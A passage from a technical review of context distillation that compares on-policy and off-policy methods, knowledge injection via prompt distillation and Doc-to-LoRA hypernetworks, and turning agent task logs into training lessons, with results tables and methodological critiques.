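| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical prompt, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Hate-speech prompt, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Both kinds of distillation helped a lot, but the evidence that on-policy distillation was better is weaker, especially in the games. With only 128 test games, OPCD's lead was four games in Frozen Lake and three in Sokoban. For the notes experiments, the researchers saved the student every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the results. With randomly chosen notes, OPCD scored 79.7% against 78.5% in mathematics. In Frozen Lake it scored 26.5% against 22.9%, but the spread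 between runs was larger than the difference.

Ye and colleagues measured forgetting with IF-Eval, a test of following precise instructions. After training on Frozen Lake, the off-policy student lost 1.9 points and the OPCD student lost 0.6. After training on mathematics or Sokoban, the two students scored within half a point of each other. The gap was larger when a 3-billion-parameter student learned the hate-speech prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The OPCD student then scored about 4 points higher on medical questions than the off-policy student.

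In every row of the table, the student without the text outscores the original model with the text in its context. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the student's practice on extra problems that the original model never saw. The improvement may also have little to do with what the notes say. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on-policy with a teacher that had the correct solution to each problem in context. The student's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose by 10.6 points. When the teacher's context was an instruction to commit to one approach and not backtrack, the gain was 16.9 points. Even wrong solutions, or solutions to other problems, brought substantial gains. The contexts that helped most also made the teacher's predictions more certain, so part of the benefit may come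 from making the student's own predictions more certain. A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the student has learned the content of a text.

Ye and colleagues also tried passing notes from Qwen3-8B to models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Putting the notes directly into the smaller models' contexts could lower their accuracy. Accuracy rose when Qwen3-8B kept the notes in its own context and taught the smaller models on-policy. However, the comparison did not include Qwen3-8B teaching without notes, which would probably also have helped. The researchers suggest deploying the teacher to gather experience from many users and periodically moving that experience into a student, an idea they took up a month later in Online Experiential Learning.

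Accuracy in Sokoban was 53.9% with a frozen teacher but only 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's, which also sometimes made training diverge. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning uses a slowly moving average of the student's weights as the teacher, which is steadier than a teacher that changes in step with the student.

### Does it matter who writes the text?

OPCD differed from its off-policy baseline in both who wrote the training text and the direction of the KL divergence, so its lead could come from either. In *Instruct, Not Answer*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) used forward KL throughout and changed only who wrote the text. Their students translated English logic puzzles into formulas that a solver can check, and learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher that had the correct formulas in context. The students were scored on how often they got the same puzzle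 right in all four attempts. On-policy students scored 58.2% on one set of puzzles, against 51.4% for off-policy students, and 89.1% against 71.5% on another. The two methods were about level on the third set. Training on the student's own text can therefore help even when the divergence stays the same.

Yu and colleagues also found that privileged context transferred better to other sets of puzzles when it gave a few sentences of general formatting advice than when it gave the correct formulas. The advantage was 4 to 17 points in seven of eight comparisons. This fits Ye and colleagues' decision to have the model write general lessons instead of keeping whole solutions.

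Piskorz and colleagues found much less benefit from training on the student's text. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. They varied whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The best setting reached 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL gave 71–73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and did better on the student's text. Training on the student's text consistently helped only on a harder version of the arithmetic task, where accuracy was 10 to 15% higher.

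Piskorz and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the claim that on-policy training protects old abilities. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the text, average scores on other tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher. Ye and colleagues searched over a fivefold range of learning rates, so the runs they compared may have used different rates, which could account for some of the difference in forgetting. But Piskorz and colleagues' students were small, their answers were mostly short, and their teachers were larger models that had trained on the task and had no notes in context.

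One of their side experiments was close to context distillation. They instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish, then checked which language the student used. In three of the four combinations, the student switched almost completely to Spanish. In the fourth, on-policy text with reverse KL, it largely stayed with English. The researchers attribute this to the teacher, which still predicted more English after an answer had begun in English, despite its instruction. The loss is harmless here, but a useful lesson could be lost the same way if the student never starts to act on it.

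### When the student never succeeds

Hao and colleagues tested this on three models of 4 to 10 billion parameters. They had the models attempt each mathematics problem 128 times, grouped the problems by success rate, and trained on 100 problems from each group. The privileged context came from comparing the model's attempt with a reference solution. On-policy training worked better than off-policy training on problems that the student already solved more than 60% of the time, but it lost this advantage at lower success rates.

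The difference was greatest on problems where all 128 attempts had failed. The teacher did much better than the student on these, so the context contained useful information. Off-policy training transferred much of this information to the student, but on-policy training transferred almost none, even when it continued for longer. The same thing happened on 100 similar problems that the student had not trained on.

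To find out why, the researchers taught a model invented facts, such as the name of somebody's coach, with answers 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long. The model learned answers of every length quickly with off-policy training, but with on-policy training it learned the 4-token answers first, then the 8-token ones, and so on. In on-policy training, the teacher can only help with the fifth token of an answer after the student has written the first four, and a student that doesn't know the answer rarely writes those four.

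Reverse KL makes the problem worse because it gives a weaker training signal for tokens the student is less likely to write. Ye and colleagues' implementation of OPCD also computes the divergence over only the student's 256 most likely tokens, so tokens outside that list get no direct training signal.

Two studies of ordinary on-policy distillation found a similar limit. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested 27 combinations, and in all of them the trained student's accuracy on a single attempt stayed below the share of problems that the original student had solved at least once in many attempts. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students mostly on problems the students had failed, and accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, although the divergence kept shrinking. They suggest that a teacher reading a mistaken solution may continue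 the mistake. However, their main test had only 30 problems, and their teacher had no privileged context, so it had less chance to notice the error than Hao and colleagues' teacher.

OPCD's results in the games are not clearly a counterexample, even though the students began at only 6% and 9%. A student with a low average may still solve many boards occasionally, and on a tiny grid the right sequence of moves is short enough to find by chance. The debugging agent, by contrast, is very unlikely to type the name of an undocumented build script that it has never seen, so on-policy training would probably be a slow way to teach it that name.

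### Correcting only the part that went wrong

Hao and colleagues' remedy, Localized Context Distillation or LoCD, keeps the student's text up to its mistake and has the teacher write only the correction:

1. The student attempts a task and receives feedback, such as an error message or a reference solution.
2. The same model reads the attempt and the feedback, locates the passage that went wrong, and writes a hint about it.
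3. The software cuts the attempt off just before that passage. The teacher, with the hint in context, writes a replacement.
4. The student trains to match the teacher's predictions along the replacement, without the hint.
5. The updated student makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

For the debugging agent, the software would keep the log up to the first edit that had no effect. The teacher would then write the build command, and the student would train on that command in a situation it had reached by itself. The student wouldn't have to come up with the script's name first.

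The main tests used Qwen3-8B. The scores are percentages, and the off-policy method is Trajectory-Refined Distillation, in which the teacher revises the student's attempts:

| Task | Before training | Off-policy | OPCD | LoCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of eight tests | 31.8 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 48.0 |
| Programming, average of four tests | 13.0 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 17.2 |
| WebShop | 18.0 | 43.4 | 23.4 | 52.4 |
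| ALFWorld | 22.9 | 18.4 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text. LoCD also beat the next-best method in the comparison by 5.6 points on WebShop and 7.5 on ALFWorld. OPCD gained little on either. Off-policy training more than doubled the score on WebShop, where tasks have at most 10 steps, but lowered it on ALFWorld, where they can have up to 50. Compounding error would produce this pattern, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

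LoCD did worse when the correction started at a random point, when the teacher went on to write the rest of the attempt, and when the teacher had the full record in context instead of a short hint. LoCD changed the model less than the other methods did. After 100 steps of training on mathematics, about 33% of the weights the researchers examined had visibly changed, against 45% for OPCD and 46% for off-policy training.

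The results for agents come from a single training run per method. In mathematics and programming, the model had reference solutions or official explanations to help it find its mistakes, which agents in real use usually lack. On WebShop and ALFWorld, it had only feedback from the simulation, and LoCD still outperformed the other methods. But the simulation never ran the corrected steps, so a student could train on a correction that would not have worked.

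## Moving facts from documents into weights

In the simplest test of context distillation, the model has access to a document during training and later has to answer questions about it without seeing it. The model doesn't have to take actions or recover from mistakes, so the test mainly measures how well its weights store what the document said.

### Reciting a text and using it

The obvious way to teach a model a document is to continue its pre-training on the raw text. This raises the probability of each word given the words before it in the document. Questions about the document usually start with different words, so a model can almost recite the text and still answer them badly.

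Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023) measured this gap in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, using one-sentence definitions of things that were new in 2022. They tested how well a model predicted other Wikipedia sentences about them, using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 31 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens.

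GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, had a perplexity of 31.0 on the other sentences, which fell to 21.9 with the definition in its context. Fine-tuning on the definition soon made the model almost certain of the definition's own words, but only lowered perplexity on the other sentences to 28.5. Fine-tuning the larger Llama 2 7B made its perplexity on them slightly worse, raising it from 8.6 to 9.0.

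During distillation, the teacher had the definition in context, and the training text was five continuations of the definition that the model had written. The loss covered only the tokens after the name of the thing defined. Perplexity fell to 26.0 for GPT-Neo and 8.0 for Llama 2, roughly half the improvement from putting the definition in context.

Most of the information came from the teacher's probabilities rather than the practice text. With continuations written by the stronger GPT-3.5 as practice text, distillation lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity by 5.7. When the researchers replaced these with unrelated sentences, each preceded by the right name, perplexity still fell by 4.3. When they kept the right continuations but gave the teacher the wrong definition, perplexity rose by 2.6.

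Fine-tuning on the definition did better on an easier test, where the inference was almost immediate. A model was told that Dracula is a horror series and had to complete "Dracula makes me" with a word such as "scared". GPT-Neo's accuracy rose from 34.1% to 57.7% with fine-tuning and to 61.8% with distillation. But fine-tuning cut its accuracy on similar questions about other things from 34.1% to 18.3%, while distillation cut it only to 32.6%.

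### Practice questions about the document

Text that continues a definition still differs greatly from the questions people ask about a document. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024; journal version 2025), Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues had the model write practice questions instead, a method they call prompt distillation. They wanted to know whether it could match retrieval, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them in the model's context.

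The documents were four collections of about 200 passages each, from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews. Each collection had 1,000 test questions, reworded to make sense without the passage. Without seeing the test questions, the model wrote 30 times as many practice questions, or about 150 per passage. It then answered these practice questions with the passage in context. The student, the same model with a LoRA adapter, trained off-policy on the answers.

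The researchers sampled these answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. This made the answers more varied but also introduced mistakes. The mistakes did little harm because the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which still favor the best continuation after a wrong word. Ordinary fine-tuning copies the answer itself, mistakes included, and its accuracy on the Reddit questions fell from 69.8% to 64.1% when it used high-temperature answers.

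These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama-3-8B. The first column averages the four collections, and the second is for HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two different paragraphs:

| Method | One passage | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No document and no training | 35.6 | 53.0 |
| Training on the raw text | 46.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Prompt distillation | 88.4 | 73.7 |
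| Retrieval without training | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Prompt distillation and retrieval | 90.0 | 82.1 |

Replacing the raw text with questions and answers gave the largest gain, 34 points, even without a teacher's probabilities (soft labels). Distillation added about 8 more points, mostly from the soft labels, since it still averaged 87.3% when its answers were sampled at the same low temperature as those used for fine-tuning.

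Soft labels help by focusing training on what the passage adds. Suppose a passage states that a bridge opened in 1987 and the practice answer is "The bridge opened in 1987". The passage hardly changes the probabilities of the first four words, so the teacher's and student's predictions nearly match and the loss on those words is close to zero. Almost all of the training signal comes from the year. Fine-tuning on the bare answer, by contrast, also pushes the student towards "opened" and away from equally good wordings, such as "was completed". Kujanpää and colleagues argue that these unnecessary pushes slow learning and overwrite what the model had already learned.

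Their other results fit this explanation. Distillation with 20 practice questions per test question did as well as fine-tuning with about ten times as many. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, the model's average score fell from 38.3% to 34.0% after distillation and to 31.9% after fine-tuning. The researchers recovered most of the drop by filling half of each training batch with general instructions, on which the student was trained to match the original model. With this mixture and 200 practice questions per test question, the student scored 37.9% on the exam and just over 90% on questions about the documents, slightly better than retrieval.

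When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the teacher, writing the answers and supplying the probabilities, the student did worse on three of the four collections, probably because the student was also learning the bigger model's style. But a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, which wrote poor practice answers itself, did better with answers from a larger model.

Retrieval sometimes finds the wrong passage, so a model that matches it may still do worse than one given the right passage in context. Training also took a lot of compute. The main Llama runs took 24 hours on one GPU for about 200 passages, with adapters of rank 1,024, far larger than the rank-8 example in the first section.

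Distillation did less well on HotpotQA, where it closed 78% of the gap between the untrained model and retrieval, compared with 99% on the single-passage questions. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, with 75% against 96% for one and 68% against 88% for the other. Each practice question concerned one paragraph, so the student had no practice in combining facts from different paragraphs. But HotpotQA also had far more paragraphs to learn, up to 10,000, so the student may have done worse partly because it failed to remember some of them.

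### A network that writes the adapter

*Doc-to-LoRA* avoids most of the cost of training on each document, because a second network, trained in advance, writes the adapter in a single pass. Researchers call a network that outputs another network's weights a hypernetwork. This one works in four steps:

1. The frozen language model reads the document. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token.
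2. The hypernetwork has eight learned queries, which attend to a layer's lists and gather what they find into eight vectors. The number stays at eight however long the document is.
3. Each vector becomes one row of A and one column of B, the two thin tables of a LoRA adapter, so the adapter has rank 8.
4. If the document is long, the software cuts it into pieces, produces an adapter for each piece and joins the tables side by side. The joined adapter makes the change B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + …, the sum of the changes for the pieces.

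The hypernetwork trains on the context-distillation loss, averaged over many documents:

L(φ) = average over C, x, y of KL( p₀(y | C, x) ‖ p_θ₀₊H(C)(y | x) )

Here θ₀ is the language model's frozen weights, H(C) is the adapter that the hypernetwork generates for document C, and φ is the hypernetwork's weights. Ordinary distillation trains a new adapter for every document, whereas this method trains only φ and then uses the hypernetwork to generate adapters for new documents. The training set contained about 3.2 million passages, with ten generated questions for each passage of web text. The language model was Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and the hypernetwork had 309 million.

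The next table compares it with distilling each document separately, on three tests with long documents. Scores are percentages of what the same model achieved with the document in its context, shortened where necessary. Times and memory are for one document in the first test:

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiFieldQA | QASPER | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1 | 104.1 | 94.5 | 40 s | 7.8 GB |
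| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 84.4 | 48.5 | 54.3 | 0.55 s | 3.8 GB |

The first method can't be used in practice because it requires the question in advance, but its results show that a rank-8 adapter can hold the answer. Doc-to-LoRA nearly matched it on 2WikiMultihopQA but lost about half of the model's performance on the other two tests. On short passages from the reading test SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA kept 86.6% of the performance and took under a tenth of a second. Distillation with 100 generated questions kept only 65.0% and took more than ten minutes.

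These comparisons make ordinary distillation look weaker than it is. Kujanpää and colleagues got nearly all of the benefit of retrieval by using about 150 questions per passage and an adapter with 128 times the rank. According to *Doc-to-LoRA*, ordinary distillation would probably outperform the hypernetwork if it used hundreds or thousands of questions per document, but the update would be much slower.

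Doc-to-LoRA also saves memory when the model answers. With a text of 128,000 tokens in context, the base model needed more than 12 GB of extra memory, while the adapted model needed less than 50 MB. In that experiment, a separately trained hypernetwork almost perfectly recovered a four-digit number hidden in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although it had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens and the language model's own context window was about 8,000. However, it had trained on the exact question used in the test, so it only had to learn to find and store one number.

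The adapters can interfere with what the model already knew. *Doc-to-LoRA* tested this by giving the hypernetwork the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asking the adapted model SQuAD questions without their passages. The adapted model scored 0.096, while the base model with the same sentence in context scored 0.201. Ordinary distillation of the sentence caused no loss. Every question in training was about the document, so the hypernetwork may have learned to produce adapters that treat all questions as if they were about the document. Adding unrelated questions to the training might fix this, but the paper did not test it.

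Newer networks of this kind have improved on the original. Zhong and colleagues' network outperforms earlier generators, including on questions that need several facts. *Internalizer* (2026) writes adapters for a far larger model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters. When given the preceding words of an unseen document, the adapted model's top prediction for the next token was correct 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than the base model's. This tests recitation, and the developers have yet to fine-tune the network on real tasks. A user with several documents also has to combine their adapters. *Latent Merger* (2026) merges the vectors from which the hypernetwork produces the adapters, then decodes the result into a single adapter.

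### Using a new fact in a second step

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on altered facts, such as a new citizenship for a person already in their training data. The models then stated the new fact correctly at least 97% of the time. But some questions required the fact as an intermediate step, such as naming the person's new head of state. When the models had to answer these without writing out their reasoning, they were right about 30% of the time, compared with 51–54% for such questions about their original knowledge.

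Self-distillation helped only a little. In this version, the model wrote roughly five two-step practice questions for each fact and answered them with the fact in context. Accuracy after training was 34–38%.

Shi traced the failure to the model's internal state. When a model reads "the country of citizenship of" followed by a name, its middle layers should represent the country, so that later layers can look up the head of state. After fine-tuning, the model could output "Japan" when asked directly, but its middle layers still mostly represented the old country. The later layers could still look up a head of state, but they were getting the wrong input. When Shi replaced the middle-layer state with the one the model had while reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence, accuracy on one model rose from at most 28% to about 55%.

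Shi's remedy adds a term to the loss that pulls the model's internal state towards the one it has when it reads the new country's name. Accuracy rose to 62–71%, higher than the models' accuracy with their original knowledge. Context distillation usually compares only output probabilities, so it can succeed on direct questions without making this internal change. However, Shi's facts contradicted what the models had already learned, and entirely new facts may be easier to use.

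Combining two facts is much easier when the model can reason in writing, because it can write down the first fact and then read it from its context. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents about invented categories, then used reinforcement learning to train it to recall relevant facts before answering. On questions that required combining two facts, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in context. The habit carried over to a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning had not covered.

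### Asked in the other direction

Reasoning in writing helped much less when a question reversed a learned fact. As the first section described, Lampinen and colleagues found that a model trained on names followed by descriptions could almost never produce the name from the description. Chaudhry and colleagues tested the same problem, for example by asking for the name of "the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken".

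Training on sentences that start with the name raises p(description | name). The question needs p(name | description). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) × p(name) / Σ p(description | other name) × p(other name)

where the sum runs over all the names, including the right one. But a language model doesn't work out the right-hand side when it answers. It computes the probability of the name directly from its weights, and training in the other direction may have left that probability almost unchanged. When the sentence is in context, attention can match the description in the question to the description in the text and pick up the name beside it.

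After reinforcement learning, the model got around the problem in a way that resembles working through the formula one name at a time. It recalled a name and then the fact about that person, which is the direction in which it had learned the facts. It rejected Cassidy Hammond, who designed a floating city, and Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, and continued through more than a dozen others.

This search worked better than fine-tuning alone, which failed even with 16 attempts per question. But the model was still usually wrong on a single attempt and did much worse than a model with the facts in context. It sometimes misremembered a description while checking, and it could only check names it could recall. The researchers had made recall easier by training the model to produce random names from the list, which had only 120. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate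 the Reversal Curse* (2026) also points out that step-by-step reasoning does not guarantee access to a fact that the weights store only in the forward direction.

Context distillation can avoid the search if the practice questions cover each fact in both directions. With the document in context, the teacher can easily answer who swam with the Kraken, and the student can train on that answer. Lampinen and colleagues used a similar method, with one prompt to rephrase and reverse single sentences and another to draw inferences across the whole collection.

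Adding such inferences seems to help only with the facts they cover. When Chaudhry and colleagues added them for one set of facts, the model did no better on a second set that had only its original documents. If the debugging agent practices only on questions about which script applies a change to the settings, it may learn to name the script but still be unable to explain what the script does when it sees the name in a colleague's notes.

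## How an agent's task record becomes training data

The lesson is usually explicit in a document, but not in an agent's log. The debugging agent's log contains one useful discovery among hours of failed edits and test output, and the agent never wrote it down as a rule. Before a developer can distil the experience, a person or a model has to find the discovery and state it in a way that helps on other tasks.

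Most methods do this in a loop:

1. The agent works on tasks, and the software saves its trajectories, the full records of what it observed, reasoned and did.
2. A language model reads the trajectories and writes lessons, short texts about what to do next time.
3. The teacher gets the lessons in its context, and the student trains to match the teacher without them.
4. The developer deploys the student, which produces new trajectories for the next round.

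*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, March 2026) describes a complete version of this loop, called OEL, which uses the same training procedure as OPCD. OEL suits a developer whose model works on users' computers. The developer receives the logs but can't run the users' software, so all the training has to use saved text.

### Successes, failures or both

Dong and colleagues tested OEL on Frozen Lake and Sokoban, the grid games from the OPCD experiments, again without telling the models the rules. After every move, the game returned a new map and a line of text, such as a notice that the move was illegal or had reached the goal. The researchers call OEL reward-free because nobody has to write a scoring function or label the results. But the model can still tell from the game's text whether it won, and many real tasks don't provide that feedback.

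OEL learns from both successful and failed attempts. Keeping only successes would give cleaner data but could discard the most useful part of a record. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to make a project work with a new release of a library. The agent replaces an old function everywhere, breaks something else, undoes the change and writes a small local fix that passes all the tests. A student trained only on clean successes never sees an agent undo a mistake.

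Zhou, Wu and colleagues ran a similar loop with Qwen3-8B on the household tasks of ALFWorld to compare lessons from successes with lessons from failures (*Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, 2026). The student completed 69.4% of the tasks with lessons from successes only, 72.6% with lessons from failures only, and 76.6% with both. But the first two figures come from single runs, and on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the three scores were within a point of each other.

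Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents learned much less from failures in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. They tested three systems that store lessons as text and leave the weights frozen. Each agent worked through tasks that it had already failed three times, and learned only from its new failures. The lessons helped with some of the same tasks on a retry, but rarely with new ones, even after 800 tasks. Lessons from successes helped considerably more with new tasks. Showing the agent how its attempts had scored, or giving it ten extra turns to investigate a failure, helped only a little.

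The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' teacher also had successful trajectories from similar tasks in its context, so it had examples of what works even when the lessons came only from failures. An agent that has never succeeded at a kind of task may have little worth distilling.

### From a log to a lesson

In OEL, the deployed model reads its own trajectories one at a time and adds to a growing list of lessons:

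e′ᵢ ~ p₀(· | τᵢ, eᵢ₋₁), eᵢ = [eᵢ₋₁ ; e′ᵢ]

Here τᵢ is the i-th trajectory, e′ᵢ is the text the model writes about it, and eᵢ is the list so far. The prompt asks for likely rules of the game and winning strategies that apply beyond the current map. One version limits the model to one or two items per trajectory. The list is complete after 15 to 50 trajectories. The software produces ten lists this way, each with a different random seed, and doesn't select the best one because that would require a score.

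Dong and colleagues also tried giving the model raw trajectories instead of lessons. These are the percentages of Sokoban maps that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in the first round:

| Added text | Text in context | After training, without the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – |
| Raw trajectories | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Lessons | 18.2 | 21.4 |

The raw trajectories helped a little in context, but training on them barely helped. Dong and colleagues attribute this to noise in the records. Raw records can still be valuable if the software selects them well. Zhou and colleagues gave their teacher two past successes on similar tasks. Without these, the student's success rate on ScienceWorld fell from 23.4% to 15.1%, about the same as before training, while removing the lessons lowered it by less than one percentage point. The lessons mattered more on ALFWorld, where removing them lowered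 the success rate by 5 points and removing the past successes lowered it by 1.6.

A lesson can also concern a single task. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) prompts the model to find the earliest mistake that made failure likely and to write lessons for that task, noting when each applies. Such lessons can be more precise than OEL's but apply less widely. Zhou and colleagues used both kinds, giving their teacher lessons shared across a type of task and comments on each step of the current trajectory. The model wrote these comments after seeing how the trajectory ended.

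*Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) replaces written lessons with lists of numbers. A second network produces these from past trajectories for the teacher's context, and training adjusts that network along with the student. This removes the need to design an extraction prompt, but people can't check the result by reading it.

Checking is important because models often write bad lessons. Zhao and colleagues reviewed lessons by hand and counted four kinds of fault, several of which could occur in one update. For Qwen3.5-27B on ALFWorld, with lessons stored as a memory of reasoning strategies, the counts were:

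- 46.5% of updates gave the wrong cause for a failure.
- 41.3% recommended something that had contributed to the failure.
- 32.6% overstated an observation, such as turning "go back before a new search" into a rule to go back from every results page.
- 35.5% gave instructions likely to cause further failures.

OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, in another of the three systems, still gave the wrong cause in 31.0% of its ALFWorld updates. These agents didn't know that their attempts had failed, so error rates may be lower when the outcome is clear. Even when the researchers kept only the lessons they had verified, final scores on new tasks were no better than without any lessons in four of five configurations, because the lessons were too specific to the original tasks.

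The lessons in OEL weren't always right either. In its version of Sokoban, the player pushes a box, marked X, onto a target, marked O. The four example lessons that Dong and colleagues print treat walking to O as the goal, and one lists X as an obstacle. Yet training the model on its own lessons nearly tripled its pass rate. Some of the benefit may have come from sounder advice in the same lessons, such as checking the current board before each move.

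For the debugging agent, a model reading the log might write either of these lessons:

- In the payment service, run the build script after every edit to the settings file.
- If an edit to a settings file has no effect, print the settings that the running program has loaded before editing again.

It might also conclude that tests in this project usually need several edits before they pass, which fits the log but is useless. If the agent works on many projects, the lesson about printing the settings is the best one to distil. That lesson also suits on-policy training better, because the student is more likely to print the settings unprompted.

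### The same moment with and without the lesson

The training examples don't have to come from the job that produced the lesson. Suppose another saved trajectory shows the agent working on a mail service. The teacher and the student then get these inputs (the probabilities are invented):

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson | If an edit to a settings file has no effect, print the settings that the running program has loaded before editing again. | None |
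| Task | Make the mail service stop after three retries instead of five. | The same |
| Record so far | The agent changed the limit in the settings file to 3. The test still counted five retries. | The same |
| Probability of editing the file again | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Probability of printing the loaded settings | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The two inputs differ only in the lesson, so the lesson causes the difference in probabilities. Training raises the student's probability from 0.25 towards the teacher's 0.90.

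To make such examples, OEL cuts a second set of saved trajectories just before each of the agent's replies. At each cut, the student writes one reply without any lessons in its context. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model that started the round, scores the reply with one of the ten lists in its context. Training then reduces the reverse divergence, as in OPCD. Nobody carries out the student's reply, so the developer doesn't need access to the game. But the student also gets no feedback from the game on its new behaviour until the developer deploys it.

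Each round of training took 20 or 100 steps of 64 games, for a total of 1,280 or 6,400 games of at most five turns. On Frozen Lake, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 7.3% of the test maps without lessons, 23.8% with its own lessons in context, and 31.1% after training. Lessons from a 4-billion-parameter model helped it less: it solved 18.0% with them in context and 22.7% after training. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's lessons may describe strategies the smaller one can't carry out. They always tested the student as it was after the last training step, unlike in the OPCD experiments.

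### Deleting the skill from finished work

*SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) starts from lessons that already exist as text. Many agents can load skills, which are packages of written instructions for jobs such as reviewing code. But only 3.2% of 3.35 million records of real use showed an agent loading a skill and then continuing to work. Liu and colleagues wanted the model to follow the most widely useful skills without loading them.

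They made the training data in four steps:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rated 44,960 of the records on the quality of the work, whether the agent had followed the skill, and how useful the skill would be for other tasks.
2. In good records with a widely useful skill, the software deleted the command that loaded the skill, the skill's text and the agent's remarks about it. Claude rewrote passages where a simple deletion wouldn't work.
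3. Automatic checks and another review by Claude removed faulty edits and left 10,037 records.
4. The student trained on the agent's words and tool commands in these records with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

If the lesson about settings were such a skill, the edited record would show an agent printing the loaded settings right after a failed edit, with nothing in the context to explain why. The student would learn to do this unprompted. This resembles off-policy context distillation without soft labels, because the student copies the action the agent took with the skill in context. The method needs no live environment, since the records already contain the results of every command.

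To test the students, Liu and colleagues cut 348 records off just before the agent loaded a skill. Each model continued without the skill for up to three replies, and Claude scored the continuation from 1 to 5. A second test had 228 tasks that called for a specialised skill, such as instructions for a private system, which the model still needed to load:

| Model and training | Change in score | Preferred to the original model | Loaded a skill when needed |
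|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | – | – | 50.0% |
| Skill text left in | +0.42 | 58.9% | – |
| Skill text removed | +1.23 | 82.8% | 13.2% |
| Removed, with some intact records | +1.00 | 75.9% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, original | – | – | 65.4% |
| Skill text left in | −0.37 | 35.1% | – |
| Skill text removed | +0.45 | 62.4% | 7.0% |
| Removed, with some intact records | +0.22 | 54.9% | 65.8% |

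Removing the skill text from every record taught the students to work without skills, including the ones they still needed. Adding one intact record for every four edited ones fixed this but reduced the improvements to 42.8% for the small model and 7.3% for the large one. The paper's headline figures of 54.4% and 24.8% come from students trained without the intact records, and the large student also trained on twice the usual amount of data.

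It is also unclear what the students learned. The small model did about as well on tasks whose skills never appeared in its training. On those tasks, Claude preferred it to the original model 82.2% of the time. This is encouraging for transfer, but it suggests the model learned general working habits from well-rated records more than the content of particular skills. The students trained with the skill text left in gained less from the same records, but they often tried to load a skill that the test withheld, which may have lowered their scores.

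Claude also rated the records, edited them and judged the results, so the students may have partly learned to produce what Claude rates highly. Liu and colleagues trained each model once per setting. Their test replayed recorded tool results instead of running the models' commands, so it didn't measure whether a student could finish a real task.

### Deploying the student and collecting again

After each round of OEL, the new student plays more games and writes new lessons. In both games, the pass rate levelled off as lessons filled the context, rose above that level after training, and rose further in the next round. On Frozen Lake, models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all improved from the first round to the second. By the third round, the smallest model's replies were about 70% of their original length.

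Dong and colleagues also compared on-policy and off-policy training over two rounds on Frozen Lake. The on-policy student solved more maps and stayed close to its original score on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, while the off-policy student's IF-Eval score clearly fell. These trials were short, with only two or three rounds on one small game at a time, and each round's lessons concerned the same rules as the last.

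Collecting new task records also keeps the lessons up to date. By the third round of Zhou and colleagues' loop, the student completed 67.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when the researchers regularly updated the teacher's context, but 59.7% when they kept reusing the lessons and trajectories from the first round.

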